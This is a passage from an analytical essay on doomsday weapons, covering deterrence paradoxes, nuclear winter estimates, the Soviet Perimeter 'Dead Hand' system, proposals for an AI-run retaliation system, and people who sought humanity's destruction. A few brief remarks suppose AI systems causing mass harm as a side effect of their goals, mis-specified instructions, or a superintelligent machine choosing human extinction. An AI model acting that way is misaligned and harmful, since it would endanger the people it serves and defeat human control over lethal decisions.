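In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka examines the state of mind behind such threats. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It cannot bluff, because leaks or espionage would probably reveal the bluff. If the attack comes anyway, retaliation will kill many millions of innocent people, delay the world's recovery, and perhaps produce enough fallout to end the human race. The nation knows all this and knows that retaliating would be wrong.

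He calls this a special deterrent situation, which has four conditions. First, to prevent a very harmful and unjust offence, the defender probably has to genuinely intend to harm innocent people if the offence occurs. Second, that intention would very likely prevent the offence. Third, the offence and the threatened response would both do very great harm, and the response would do roughly as much as the offence or less. Fourth, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

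Kavka also assumes that when a huge amount of harm and injustice is at stake, an agent morally should take the course with the best expected results, provided it carries at most a small risk of doing something evil in itself. In a special deterrent situation, that course is to form the intention to retaliate, because doing so will probably prevent a catastrophe without anyone having to act on it. It can therefore be right to intend an act that one knows would be wrong.

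Most people believe the opposite of Kavka's conclusion. He offers a counterexample himself, in which a man intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again. The neighbour keeps quiet and nobody dies, but the man is about as bad as if he had killed him. Kavka answers that a deterrent intention changes what the opponent does and, if it works, prevents the situation in which anyone would have to act on it. A person normally intends to do something because he wants to do it or wants what it will bring. A deterrer wants to have the intention and may have no wish to carry it out, though he must be willing to run some risk of doing so.

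A state could want Kahn's machine for the fear it produces, and accept some chance that everyone dies, without wanting that outcome. An analyst who correctly concluded that the state's leaders did not wish to kill all humans would learn very little about the danger.

Kavka's paradox is about morality. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) distinguishes it from a parallel paradox about rationality, in which forming an intention serves a person's ends but carrying it out would not. He argues that the two paradoxes coincide when the stakes are high enough, because it would then be morally wrong to pursue good ends irrationally. The philosopher David Gauthier denies the paradox about rationality. He holds that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent policy, it is rational to carry out the acts that the policy requires. Lewis replies that forming an intention today and retaliating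 tomorrow are different actions, so one can be right and the other wrong, though "the sad thing" is that the first may cause the second. Like Gauthier, Dworkin (1985) links the threat to the act, holding in *Nuclear Intentions* that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

Lewis's argument seems stronger than Gauthier's when applied to a doomsday weapon. On Gauthier's view, a government whose country is already lost could rationally kill everyone else because it had been rational to threaten to. But on both views, a government can have good reasons to make the threat without wanting the deaths, which is enough to explain why it would want such a machine.

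The paradox about intention has a sequel. Kavka argues that a fully rational and moral agent cannot form the intention at all. Such an agent sees conclusive reasons against retaliating and cannot sincerely plan to ignore them, so he is "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". An automatic machine offers a way out. Lewis lists automatic retaliation among the ways to deter someone without forming a conditional intention to retaliate. Once the machine is running, nobody has to be willing to do anything. The decision moves back to the day when the owners switch it on, and the intent becomes delegated intent. (The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation.)

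The machine still raises the moral question, and Kavka's defence does not cover it under his 1978 definition, because it threatens far more harm than the attack it is meant to prevent. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he replaced the comparison of harms with one that includes probabilities, requiring that a utilitarian calculation substantially favour having the intention. A doomsday threat could meet this requirement if it were reliable enough, and Kahn's figures give an idea of how reliable it would have to be.

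Suppose that the chance of an all-out war without the machine is *p*, and that the war would kill 200 million people, the higher of the figures that Kahn thought the United States and NATO reluctantly lived with. With the machine, the chance that it goes off is *q*, and it kills the three billion people who were alive in 1960. The machine lowers the expected number of deaths only if

*q* × 3,000 million < *p* × 200 million

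so *q* has to be less than one-fifteenth of *p*. If the chance of war over some period is 15 percent without the machine, the chance that the machine goes off must be below 1 percent, including false alarms and coding errors as well as real attacks. A substantial advantage would require a smaller chance still, and this calculation gives no weight to later generations. A planner who thinks mainly about making an attack unlikely will miss how quickly the number of deaths can cancel the benefit.

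Lewis thought philosophers should not apply the paradox to real American policy. He called the case of paradoxical nuclear deterrence "completely bogus" and said it contributed only mischief to public debate. Real deterrence may, for example, work by leaving an enemy uncertain about what will happen, and retaliation may serve some purpose beyond revenge. Kahn's machine is a purer case of the paradox than any real arsenal because using it could serve no purpose once deterrence had failed.

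### Ellsberg's claim

Kahn asked how many lives Americans would risk to protect themselves from surprise attack if they would not risk three billion, which he called a fundamental problem. He thought the United States and NATO could already reluctantly imagine one or two hundred million immediate deaths, partly because they considered such a war unlikely. He was confident that, if asked explicitly, they would not buy a system whose malfunction could kill one or two billion people. They would accept a weaker deterrent instead, or even consider a dangerous degree of disarmament.

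Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's at RAND, believed that the United States had built something of this kind without ever facing the choice. Ellsberg had drafted nuclear war plans for Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, in the early 1960s, and later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. He writes in *Omnicide*, an extract from his book *The Doomsday Machine*, that the United States and Russia "each have an actual Doomsday Machine".

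He means the whole arrangement of weapons, people, communications, plans, training and doctrine, not a buried device with a computer attached. This arrangement could destroy civilisation after a warning or during a crisis. The probability is unknown but, in his view, possibly high. People still make the decisions, but they have only minutes to launch the land-based missiles before an incoming attack could destroy the missiles, so a false alarm could start a war. By Kahn's criteria, this arrangement is more controllable than the Doomsday Machine but more prone to accidents.

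Ellsberg's main evidence about intentions is a 1961 forecast by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces. They expected that carrying out their plans for general war would kill about 600 million people, a fifth of the world's population. Just over half would have died in the Soviet Union and China. The rest would have died in Eastern Europe, among America's allies and in neutral countries, many of them from fallout. Ellsberg thinks a better estimate would have been a third to a half of humanity.

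The plan behind these horrifying figures was not a doomsday weapon, because its planners expected about four-fifths of humanity to survive. Edward Teller likewise told Ellsberg in 1982 that thermonuclear weapons could not possibly kill more than a quarter of the world's people. Ellsberg's claim that the arsenals could kill nearly everyone depends on nuclear winter, which the planners of 1961 had not considered.

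Ellsberg also disputes the official account of the weapons' purpose. In *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, he says that deterring a surprise Soviet attack was never the only purpose of American nuclear planning, or even the main one. He says planners secretly sought to limit damage to the United States and its allies and to achieve some kind of victory in a two-sided war. Inference's *Striking Second First*, a largely admiring review, calls it extraordinary that the book's index has no entry for "deterrence". Historians can disagree about how much each purpose mattered, but neither deterring an attack nor winning a war requires killing nearly everyone.

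### Nuclear winter and its critics

In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the study that made nuclear winter widely known. The argument is that nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and the fires would lift large amounts of smoke into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The smoke would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Temperatures would fall, crops would fail, and people would starve in countries that no bomb had hit. Ellsberg gives a severe version in which the smoke stays for a decade or more, the cold matches the last Ice Age, and nearly everyone starves within a year or two. He concludes that carrying out the American plans of the early 1960s would have killed almost all of the three billion people then alive, though probably not everyone.

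Other climate scientists soon questioned how severe the cooling would be. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported milder cooling from a more detailed model and considered the most apocalyptic conclusions extremely improbable, though they still thought the disruption to farming could be very serious. In the 2000s, newer climate models again predicted severe cooling. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

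Much of the disagreement is about the first steps, before the climate model begins. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory simulated the fires from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to affect the climate much. Alan Robock, a leading nuclear winter researcher, and his colleagues objected that the simulation had too little fuel and ran for too short a time. Nobody can settle this by experiment. Large wildfires and the cities burned in the Second World War give some evidence, but modern cities contain different materials, and a nuclear war would burn many cities at once.

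The US National Academies reviewed the subject at the request of Congress and reported in 2025. They found large uncertainties at every stage, including how the war would go, how much would burn, how high the smoke would rise, and how farming and trade would respond. Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State published crop modelling the same year in which world maize production fell by about 80 percent in the worst case. Such studies assume a given amount of smoke, so they can estimate how bad a nuclear winter would be for food but not how likely a war is to cause one.

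RAND returned to the question in 2024 in an assessment of six global risks, from supervolcanoes to artificial intelligence. Moon, LaTourrette and colleagues accept that nuclear war could lead to nuclear winter but judge it unlikely to pose a risk of human extinction. The death toll could still be enormous. If five billion of today's roughly eight billion people died, three billion would be left, about as many as were alive when Kahn wrote. By that estimate, a large nuclear war would be the worst catastrophe in human history but would not kill nearly everyone. Ellsberg's conclusion about the early 1960s goes further and depends on severe assumptions at several uncertain steps.

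### A side effect of other aims

The deaths in these forecasts would have come about for different reasons. Planners wanted the Soviet government to fear the destruction of its country, so at least some of the threatened deaths there were a means of deterrence and were conditionally intended. Others would have resulted from strikes on military targets in or near cities. Deaths from fallout in allied and neutral countries were a foreseen side effect, because the Joint Chiefs expected them but their plan would have worked just as well if no fallout had reached those countries. The forecasts did not include worldwide famine, so if the severe version of nuclear winter is right, famine was an unforeseen side effect in 1961.

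Ellsberg agrees about the intention, despite the title of his book: "We did not set out intentionally to acquire a doomsday capability." He also says that if the two countries removed this capability, neither would have any strategic reason to rebuild it. That is good evidence that the capability was a side effect. Kahn's machine would lose its purpose if it could no longer kill everyone, whereas an arsenal that could not cause a nuclear winter would still do what its planners wanted. Ellsberg proposes to start by dismantling America's land-based missiles, and he expects resistance from institutions that value those missiles for other reasons.

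Kahn thought a state was unlikely to build a doomsday machine inadvertently, partly because it was so hard to build but mostly because public discussion was making decision-makers aware of the problem. But public discussion could alert them only to dangers that somebody had noticed, and in 1960 nobody was discussing the smoke from a nuclear war, which might cause famine. No official had to approve a weapon for that purpose, because the weapons that might produce the smoke were already being bought to destroy airfields, cities and military headquarters. In some AI threat models, harm arises in a similar way, as a by-product of a system's goals.

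The governments concerned have been able to read the research since 1983, and they have kept thousands of warheads, although far fewer than at the height of the Cold War. The possible famine is now foreseeable. But an official could know that some scientists predict it without expecting it, and could honestly believe, given the present evidence, that most of humanity would survive. On the public evidence, the arsenals therefore do not meet the definition of a doomsday weapon. They would meet it if their owners came to expect the severe version of the famine and kept the same weapons and plans.

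No state is known to have built Szilard's bomb or Kahn's machine, perhaps because none intended to kill everyone. Yet two states still acquired the ability to kill hundreds of millions of people, and possibly billions, while pursuing other aims.

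## The Dead Hand: retaliation decided in advance

In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system for ordering a nuclear strike after the country's leaders were dead. Some people called it the Dead Hand. It was close to the computer in Kahn's Doomsday Machine, but it was not connected to a weapon like Kahn's.

Perimeter is a command system for existing missiles. It can kill only the people those missiles would kill if a living leader ordered the launch, so it is not a doomsday weapon. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who had become a researcher at the Brookings Institution, nevertheless called it a "doomsday machine" in the *New York Times* (*Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, 1993). Perimeter increased the chance that the missiles would be launched after a surprise attack had destroyed Moscow.

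### From the Kremlin to the missiles

Soviet leaders feared "decapitation", a first strike that would kill them before they could order a reply. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the late arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that the United States had encouraged this fear. President Jimmy Carter signed a secret directive in 1980 that put the Soviet leadership among the targets, and American officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know. In 1983 the United States began stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Kremlin thought they could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, later reasoned that the Pershings' only possible target was the leadership, since they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

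Work on Perimeter began in 1974, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student paper that draws on Hoffman's book. The idea therefore can't have come from the Pershings, which probably made an existing project more urgent.

In Hoffman's account, a leader who received warning of an attack could switch Perimeter on and pass the decision about retaliation to three or four duty officers in a concrete sphere deep underground. The officers had a checklist of three conditions: someone in authority had switched the system on, the bunker had lost contact with the Kremlin and the military commanders, and there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three held, the officers could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles below. Blair adds that the orders could bypass the missile crews.

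The Soviet armed forces rehearsed this retaliation on 13 November 1984 by firing two long-range missiles forty minutes apart. Blair reports that the first missile relayed the order that launched the second. American intelligence tracked both missiles, but the launches looked like an ordinary test.

### How automatic it was

The main witnesses disagree about what happened in the bunker. One was Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel and communications specialist who worked on Perimeter in 1984 and later spoke about it to Blair, Hoffman and others. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects interviews that John Hines conducted for the Pentagon with former Soviet officers and engineers, including several more of the witnesses. Among them were Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles;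 Andrian Danilevich, who had written strategy for the General Staff, the highest military body; and Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer who said he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger.

| Witness | Did an automatic trigger go into service? | What people did once the system was on |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Yes, but it stayed off except in a crisis | Nothing: nobody needed to push a button |
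| Danilevich, 1992 | No, the idea was too dangerous | Someone launched the command rocket |
| Surikov, 1993 | No, the chief of the General Staff rejected it | He did not say |
| Blair, 1993 | Yes | A small team carried out mechanical procedures |
| Yarynich and Hoffman | Only in part | A few officers decided whether to launch |

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "automatic", which can describe the sensors that detect an attack, the decision to launch the command rockets, or the relaying of orders from the rockets to the missiles. Nobody disputes that the relaying was automatic; the disagreement is about the decision. Danilevich's interview, published by the National Security Archive, shows how easily the stages are confused. He first told Hines that a hit on the Soviet Union would lead to the launch of a command rocket, which sounds automatic. When Hines pointed out that someone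 had to push a button to launch the rocket in the equivalent American system, Danilevich agreed and said that the automatic part came afterwards.

In Kataev's account, as Rijmenants (2010) summarises it, the Dead Hand was one of two triggers for the same command missiles. This offers another way to reconcile the witnesses, since some may have been describing the manual trigger and others the automatic one.

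This does not resolve the conflict between Korobushin and Surikov. Korobushin told Hines, in an interview also published by the National Security Archive, that the automatic system was in place. Nine months later Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, whom Surikov identified as Korobushin. At least one of them was mistaken or misleading Hines. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that Hines's team recognised how time and selective memory distort such interviews.

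The American accounts are also not fully independent, because Blair and Hoffman shared a source. Hoffman writes in an obituary of Yarynich, carried by West Hawaii Today, that Yarynich had given Blair key details in the early 1990s. Blair also had other sources, including Russians who had operated the system and American officials who confirmed parts of it. At the time, The Independent reported that other specialists thought Blair's claim unlikely but by no means impossible.

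The version in which officers make the decision seems the most probable. Yarynich had worked on the system and visited the bunkers, and Surikov and Danilevich both said that the General Staff's side had rejected full automation. Blair's small team and Hoffman's duty officers may even be the same people. If so, Blair and Hoffman disagree about whether the officers had a real choice, which is harder to establish than whether they had the means to launch.

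### Why the planners kept officers in the bunker

Hoffman uses the name Dead Hand for the fully automatic version. He says that Soviet planners drew it up but decided against it because they thought it too risky to leave the decision to retaliate to computers, so they built what he calls a "human firewall". Danilevich gave Hines the same reason, saying that "automation is automation" and that such a system could cause an accidental nuclear war. He also recalled that flocks of geese had caused false warnings of attack.

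In Surikov's account, senior officers rejected the automatic design after the director of his institute and the Central Committee secretary in charge of military industry had approved it. Kahn had seen a similar split in his briefings around 1960, when most officers disliked the Doomsday Machine and a few scientists and engineers were drawn to it. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and Surikov's account may be biased because he had lost the argument he was describing.

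By 1992 Danilevich also thought automation no longer served much purpose. Warning had improved and missiles could launch within seconds, which left time to gather several decision-makers. Mobile missiles and submarines gave the country a reserve that an enemy could hardly destroy. These reasons for doing without the automatic trigger were weaker in the 1970s, when Surikov's colleagues and others were looking for a way to guarantee retaliation.

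### A machine to calm its owners

Perimeter's builders said they wanted to restrain their own side. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), a magazine article based on interviews, quotes Yarynich as saying the system took "unique responsibility" away from leaders. In a passage reprinted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, says the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

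Without Perimeter, a country that feared decapitation would rely on launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Blair says in PBS Frontline's *Russian Roulette* that Russian procedure allowed ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide. A leader who expects to lose the ability to retaliate has a strong reason to fire on an ambiguous signal. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait. If the signal was false, nothing would happen, and if it was real, the officers could still order the reply. Barrett's RAND paper on how a nuclear war might start by mistake, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, reports that one school of thought considers Perimeter less dangerous than launch on warning for this reason.

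Perimeter protected the orders, but the argument works only if leaders believe that enough missiles would survive too. Surikov told Hines that well-informed Soviet leaders doubted any part of the force could ride out an attack and respond effectively, and that the basic posture was therefore pre-emption. Danilevich denied that anyone at the political level had considered striking first. But Korobushin, who insisted that the Soviet Union would only ever retaliate, described forces built to launch before the enemy's warheads arrived, with a control system that could deliver the decision to every launch site in thirteen seconds. Blair told PBS after the Cold War that Russia relied on launch on warning more than ever.

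Perimeter does not seem to have replaced the fast launch it was supposed to make unnecessary. Its builders may have sincerely hoped it would, though they also had a reason to claim a benign purpose for a frightening machine. There is no public evidence that anyone switched it on in a real crisis, so it is impossible to say whether the system would have calmed a frightened leader.

### A deterrent that nobody knew about

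The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret throughout the Cold War. This seems absurd, because a secret doomsday machine is, as Slate puts it, "no good for deterrence, only for retaliation by extinction". Even after Blair's article, the system was not widely known. Thompson's article, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reports that when James Woolsey, who had directed the CIA from 1993 to 1995, heard that the Soviets had built a doomsday device, he said, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

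Barrett argues that Perimeter's most important audience was in Moscow. If generals were confident that retaliation would follow whatever happened, they might accept Perimeter as an alternative to pre-emption or launch on warning. This fits the builders' own account, and the Americans would not need to know about a system meant to reassure Soviet generals. Hoffman admitted that he had no proof of why the Soviets kept the system secret, but he guessed they feared the Americans would target it if they knew about it.

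Danilevich's interview suggests that Moscow thought it could threaten retaliation without revealing Perimeter. Soviet officials from the defence minister down declared that a single American nuclear weapon would bring a full nuclear response. Danilevich told Hines that these statements were propaganda and that the leaders would have met to discuss what to do. The declared policy was therefore at least partly a bluff, and Moscow kept Perimeter secret even though it could have made some of that policy believable.

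None of this satisfied Yarynich, who told Hoffman that the secrecy was "utter stupidity". Both men thought openness would have been safer. In a crisis, an American planner might have recommended killing the Soviet leadership to prevent retaliation, without knowing that the Soviets had spent years making sure they could retaliate anyway.

### Who intends the launch

Suppose a Soviet leader switches Perimeter on and dies an hour later in a real attack. The officers see that all three conditions hold and launch the rockets. At that point, there may be no one who wants the resulting deaths. The leader is dead, and the officers may privately think the strike pointless but carry it out because their orders require it.

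The leader is like the father whose executor carries out his will, but his intent counts as delegated only if the harm happens because of the earlier arrangement, and not because the person carrying it out has decided afresh that it is worth doing. If that condition holds, the dead leader intends the launch. He formed the intent when he switched the system on, at the latest, and his instruction remains in force after his death.

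The officer also intends to launch the rockets and knows what will follow. With an officer in the bunker, a launch requires both his intent and the leader's, though the leader may already be dead, whereas the fully automatic version would have required only the leader's.

Whether the leader intended the launch depends on what he told the officers. If he ordered them to launch whenever the three conditions held, they carried out his purpose. If he only gave them permission to decide, the purpose of retaliating was theirs, and he only foresaw and allowed the launch. Hoffman's statement that the officers were "empowered" to launch suggests permission, while the mechanical procedures in Blair's account suggest an order. Blair compares Perimeter with the American practice of pre-delegation, which authorized senior commanders to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders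 and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Versions of it existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Pre-delegation gave permission to people who could, at least in principle, judge the situation for themselves.

An instruction can also fail to match the purpose behind it. The Soviet leader wanted to answer an American nuclear attack, but the instruction was to launch if three conditions held. Barrett considers a large meteorite exploding over Russia while communications are failing for some other reason, and an attack by a third country. In either case the conditions might be met, and an obedient crew would start the war the leader had wanted to deter. People who set goals for AI systems can run into the same kind of mismatch.

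The human step could catch such a mistake only if the officer knew something that the sensors did not. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre, reported a satellite alarm as false, partly because it showed only five missiles and he thought a real American attack would involve many more. Perimeter's officers would have had less information. Barrett imagines one with an hour to decide, far longer than launch on warning allows, but who knows little more than that a nuclear explosion has occurred nearby and the lines to headquarters are dead.

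If an officer sees the same indications in a real attack and a false alarm, he is equally likely to refuse to launch in both. If he refuses one time in five, the chance of a mistaken launch falls by 20 percent, but so does the chance of retaliation after a real attack. A government that wants certain retaliation will train its officers to refuse less often, which removes most of the protection against mistaken launches. Better information would let officers refuse to launch in a false alarm without also refusing in a real attack.

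Beudot quotes Hoffman's judgement that crews, if well drilled, "would naturally push the button". Yarynich hoped they might not, and asked what the point would be "if half the globe is already wiped out". His hope has some support, since Beudot reports that in earlier exercises many Soviet officers who received a launch order tried to call headquarters to confirm it. An officer in the Perimeter bunker would have had nobody to call, and nobody could know beforehand what he would do.

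An analyst who estimates a threat from what living leaders want can miss intent that was delegated in advance. Burr and Savranskaya retell a general's recollection that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he was asked to push a button during a 1972 exercise, and asked whether it was definitely an exercise. An analyst could have reported Brezhnev's fear accurately and still missed that, thirteen years later, a standing arrangement allowed a launch without requiring any surviving leader to want it.

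### Automating the decision since the Cold War

Russian statements about Perimeter after 1991 are not entirely consistent. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* translates several of them. A retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, wrote that Russia took the system off combat duty in June 1995. But the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2011 that it was on duty, and in November 2018 General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the forces' main staff, said it was functioning and had been improved. Yesin did not describe how anyone activates it or how much of it is automatic. He also warned that Russia could launch only the missiles that survived a first strike, and that it might have to turn to pre-emption if the United States put missiles in Europe. He evidently did not think a working Perimeter made it safe for Russia to wait for an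 attack before launching.

Most of the arms control agreements that once eased such fears have ended. The 1987 treaty that removed the Pershing II missiles ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and the deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, publicly warned President Donald Trump during an online quarrel to remember how dangerous the Dead Hand could be. He also described the system, apparently as a joke, as nonexistent. Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response. Medvedev revealed nothing about how Perimeter works, but he brought it to the American audience that Yarynich had wanted for it.

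In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught and did research for the US Air Force, proposed an American Dead Hand, an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the forces according to responses decided in advance. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles would soon leave a president too little time to respond. Critics replied that American submarines already made retaliation close to certain, and that nobody had real data on nuclear attacks to train such a system. The submarine argument is stronger, because it means the system would be unnecessary even if engineers could make it reliable. That September, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's AI centre and promoted AI almost everywhere else in the armed forces, rejected the idea.

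In 2022 the Biden administration's nuclear policy review promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed on a narrower statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to it. Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, would probably have complied with the Lima statement, because a human officer makes the final decision, even if he knows little when he makes it.

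## Groups and individuals who wanted humanity destroyed

Unlike the officers in the Perimeter bunker, who might have launched a war that none of them wanted, a few people outside government have wanted humanity gone but had almost no way to bring that about. Their aims varied more than the word "omnicidal" suggests, and most of them expected some people to survive.

### Motives and goals

Writers on human extinction have paid more attention to weapons than to the people who might use them. In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) asks readers to choose between two imaginary worlds. In the first, nearly everyone has access to many kinds of world-ending weapon, and everyone is peaceful. In the second, only a quarter of people have access to a single such weapon, but everyone is a psychopath. The peaceful world is probably the better choice, although Torres adds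 that good character would not protect it from accidents.

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines that every person on Earth has a doomsday button. Anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to want everyone else dead and be willing to die too. States generally want to survive, which rules most of them out. Political terrorists have causes that need living people. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have won Northern Ireland by causing human extinction. That leaves religious terrorists who hope for an apocalypse, environmental extremists, people with private grievances such as some school shooters, and perhaps a superintelligent machine.

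Torres also says that the two Columbine school shooters would have pressed the button. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and wanted people to stop having children, would probably have pressed one that sterilised everyone. These are guesses, since the men are dead and nobody ever offered them the choice. Someone who murders his classmates may have no wish to kill strangers on another continent.

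Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three beliefs that could plausibly lead a whole group to seek the end of humanity. The first, which they call cathartic utopianism, is the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Some believers expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild, while others expect every human body to die and something immortal to continue. Many such believers are harmless because they think God or some other outside force will destroy the world and they only have to prepare.

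Extreme environmentalists think humanity, or at least industrial civilisation, must end so that the rest of nature can flourish. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would willingly sacrifice himself by pressing a button if it meant millions of people would die. That wish is horrifying, but it is for millions of deaths rather than billions.

The last candidate comes from moral philosophy. Negative utilitarians give priority to reducing suffering, and in the strong version of the view no amount of happiness can make up for it. In 1958 the Scottish philosopher R. N. Smart published a short objection to negative utilitarianism in the journal *Mind*. He imagined a ruler, whom he called the benevolent world-exploder, with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce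 total suffering, and the theory seems to require the ruler to use it.

Smart was attacking the theory, and most philosophers who have discussed the example take it as a reason to reject or modify negative utilitarianism. His ruler also already has a perfect weapon. A real believer would have to worry that an attempt might fail halfway and leave billions of people in misery, which by the believer's own standard would be worse than doing nothing. Torres makes the related point that a negative utilitarian would care about killing everyone and would avoid weapons that mainly cause suffering.

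People with the same motive can have different goals, so Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, classifies them by goal as well as by motive. The four possible goals are killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Motive and goal are largely independent. Ted Kaczynski and someone who wrote a manifesto for human extinction could both be motivated by the damage people do to nature, but Kaczynski would have settled for the collapse of civilisation.

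### Who was supposed to survive

Four cases come up repeatedly in discussions of people who wanted to destroy humanity. In two of them, the plan included survivors.

| | People and money | Active | Deaths and injuries | How it ended | Was everyone meant to die? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Roughly 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia; estimates of its assets ran as high as $1 billion | From the mid-1980s to 1995, with successor groups since | Thirteen killed and thousands injured in Tokyo; others killed earlier | Police raids, bankruptcy and, in 2018, thirteen executions | No, a chosen group would survive |
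| R.I.S.E. | Two founders, with sixteen members planned; no known funds | About two months in 1971 and 1972 | None | Police uncovered the plot and the founders fled to Cuba | No, the sixteen would survive |
| Gaia Liberation Front | No known membership or funds | Known from a manifesto | None known | No known campaign to end | Yes, on paper |
| Palm Springs bomber | One man and an alleged supplier; no known organisation behind them | Several months of alleged preparation | The bomber killed, four people injured | He died in the attack | Yes, as a distant hope |

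Aum Shinrikyo began as a religious organisation. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, and a group of followers ran for the Japanese parliament in 1990, and all of them lost. Aum then turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and, according to Kallenborn and Ackerman, a machine for making earthquakes. *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a shorter version of their argument published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, says that Aum hoped to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had dissolved more than three years before the Tokyo attack.

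Aum expected the war to be worse than anything in history, but it expected to survive. Torres reports that Aum taught that people with great karma would live through the war, as would those under its protection. Asahara expected to emerge as a new Christ, which would have been pointless without survivors. Aum may have expected so few survivors that the war would count as a doomsday event, but it was not omnicidal, because its hopes depended on some people living.

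The subway attack is also weaker evidence of Aum's apocalyptic aim than it looks. Torres describes it as an attempt to start a chain of events leading to the apocalypse, but Japanese judges found that Asahara wanted to disrupt a police raid he knew was coming. He could have had both aims, but wanting to stay out of prison would have given him a reason to order the attack even if he had stopped believing his own prophecies.

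R.I.S.E. came much closer to wanting everyone dead. Two young men, Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera, plotted a mass poisoning in Chicago. *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013) quotes a case study that dates the group's founding to mid-November 1971. Schwandner kept a six-page manifesto arguing that humanity was destroying itself and the planet, and that the environment could survive only if the human race was wiped out, except for a select few who would live in harmony with nature. He reportedly imagined the survivors as eight couples.

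The offer of a place among the sixteen gave recruits a reason to join. The plot targeted one city, and R.I.S.E. had no known way to extend it to the rest of the world. Pera eventually returned to the United States and received a light punishment. Schwandner seems to have died in Cuba.

The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto, quoted by Kallenborn and Ackerman, describes humanity as an "alien species", a "virus" and a "cancer" to be removed from the planet, with no exception for the group's own members. The group has no known attacks and may never have existed beyond this text. The manifesto is subtitled "A Modest Proposal", the title of Jonathan Swift's satire about eating the children of the Irish poor, and it appeared on the website of the Church of Euthanasia, a group famous for provocative stunts. The author may have been joking or serious, or may have wanted readers to be unsure, so there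 is considerable risk in treating the manifesto as a clear case of omnicidal intent.

Supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement sincerely want humanity to die out, but they want it to happen through people choosing to stop having children. Torres notes that they reject violence and coercion. A search for people who think the world would be better without humans would quickly find them, even though they pose no threat.

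### The Palm Springs bombing

Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, is the clearest recent case of a violent person who wanted all life to end. On 17 May 2025 he set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. Investigators believed he was the only person killed (Hernandez, 2025, *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died*).

In *Murder of the Universe?*, Pozzoli (2025) identifies the bomber's ideology as efilism, named for "life" spelled backwards. It emerged online in the late 2000s, and its adherents regard the extermination of all conscious organisms as morally desirable. This goes further than omnicide because it includes animals. Pozzoli distinguishes efilism from anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong, and from pro-mortalism, which holds that it is better not to exist but opposes harming other people. The bomber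 used "efilism" and "pro-mortalism" interchangeably, as have some later descriptions of him. The difference matters for anyone deciding whom to watch, because most people who hold the milder views are no danger to others.

In a recording, Bartkus said that his ultimate hope was the sterilisation of the planet. He also said that he attacked the clinic to get people's attention, and he chose it as a symbol of reproduction. He prepared a website with answers to likely questions and tried to livestream the explosion. So the bombing was a way to publicise his goal that everyone should eventually die, which he had no means of achieving.

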